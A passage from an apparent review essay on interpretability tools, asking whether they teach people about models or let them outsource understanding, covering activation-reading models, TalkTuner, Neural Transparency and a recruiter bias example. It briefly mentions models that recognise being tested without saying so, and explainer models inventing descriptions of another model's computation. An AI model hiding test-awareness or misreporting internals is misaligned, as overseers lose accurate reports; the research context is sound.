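Whether this counts as cognitive outsourcing, in Carter and Nielsen's sense, depends on the goal. Kim and colleagues distinguish between learning a concept from the model and improving the model. They would test learning by asking a person to predict the model's behaviour on new examples. Someone who could predict 55 of 100 refusals before the conversation and 75 after it would have learned something they could use without the model's help. This is close to what Carter and Nielsen meant by transformation, especially if the person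 has acquired a new concept.

When the goal is to improve the model, success means the model performs better. A user could achieve this by accepting each of the model's suggestions without understanding any of them, which would be outsourcing. Kim and colleagues anticipate the objection that such a test measures only improvement in the model. They reply that a model's help can be added to any other method, but this doesn't show that the user has learned anything.

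Conversation also relies heavily on words, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warned that putting things into words loses detail. Puzzles and examples, like those in the chess lesson, would avoid some of this loss.

In other systems, one model receives another's activations and answers questions about them in plain language. According to Huang and colleagues, the main users of these tools are expert auditors, who use them, for example, to find out whether a model recognizes that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. The model answering the questions can also make up a description that doesn't match what the other model computed.

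*Agentic-imodels* (2026) goes furthest towards outsourcing interpretation. It develops interpretability tools for AI agents to read and tests how well language models can interpret the results. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how well these tests measure what a person would understand. An agent might use such a tool effectively while the person who receives the agent's conclusion learns nothing about how the system works.

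### Mechanistic tools for other people

The other response is to use the newer methods to design interfaces for people again. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues for using interpretability for human-centred purposes, because a model's outputs alone can't explain behaviour such as deception or flattery. One of its examples is the TalkTuner dashboard.

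Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they had difficulty explaining the results to end users, and only four had run a user study. About three quarters had found the methods at least moderately helpful, though satisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

Some of the new work has reached conferences on human-computer interaction. Huang and colleagues describe Neural Transparency, which Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn presented at the 2026 conference on Intelligent User Interfaces. It helps people who set up their own chatbots by predicting, from the instructions they write, which safety-relevant traits the chatbot will show, and it displays these in a circular chart. A later version updates the chart during a conversation, which, according to the paper's title, improves users' judgement of how the chatbot's behaviour drifts.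 Huang and colleagues also report that TalkTuner improved transparency and users' experience.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small group. Each of the three tools for lay users in the survey by Huang and colleagues shares at least one author with the survey. The survey may have missed tools by other groups, but it offers no evidence of a large community doing this work.

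Huang and colleagues note that earlier efforts to explain AI to users could change people's trust and comprehension, but often had little effect on how well they did a task or how much they over-relied on the AI. Explanations worked better when users asked for them or when the system had done something unexpected. Lay users also generally preferred information about a model's confidence and the context of its answers to an explanation of its internals. So if researchers had kept designing displays of neurons for the general public, many people might have had little use for them.

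The case for showing internals is stronger when someone has a specific question they can't answer from the output. Huang and colleagues imagine a recruiter whose AI system assesses a candidate as having "limited leadership potential". With the tool they describe, the recruiter could compare two résumés that differ only in the name of a university, see where the model's processing diverges, and swap the relevant features to test whether they change the assessment. Finding a feature for the university wouldn't be enough, because a model can represent something without using it in its decision. The tool is only a proposal, but it would let someone who doesn't study models run a causal test.
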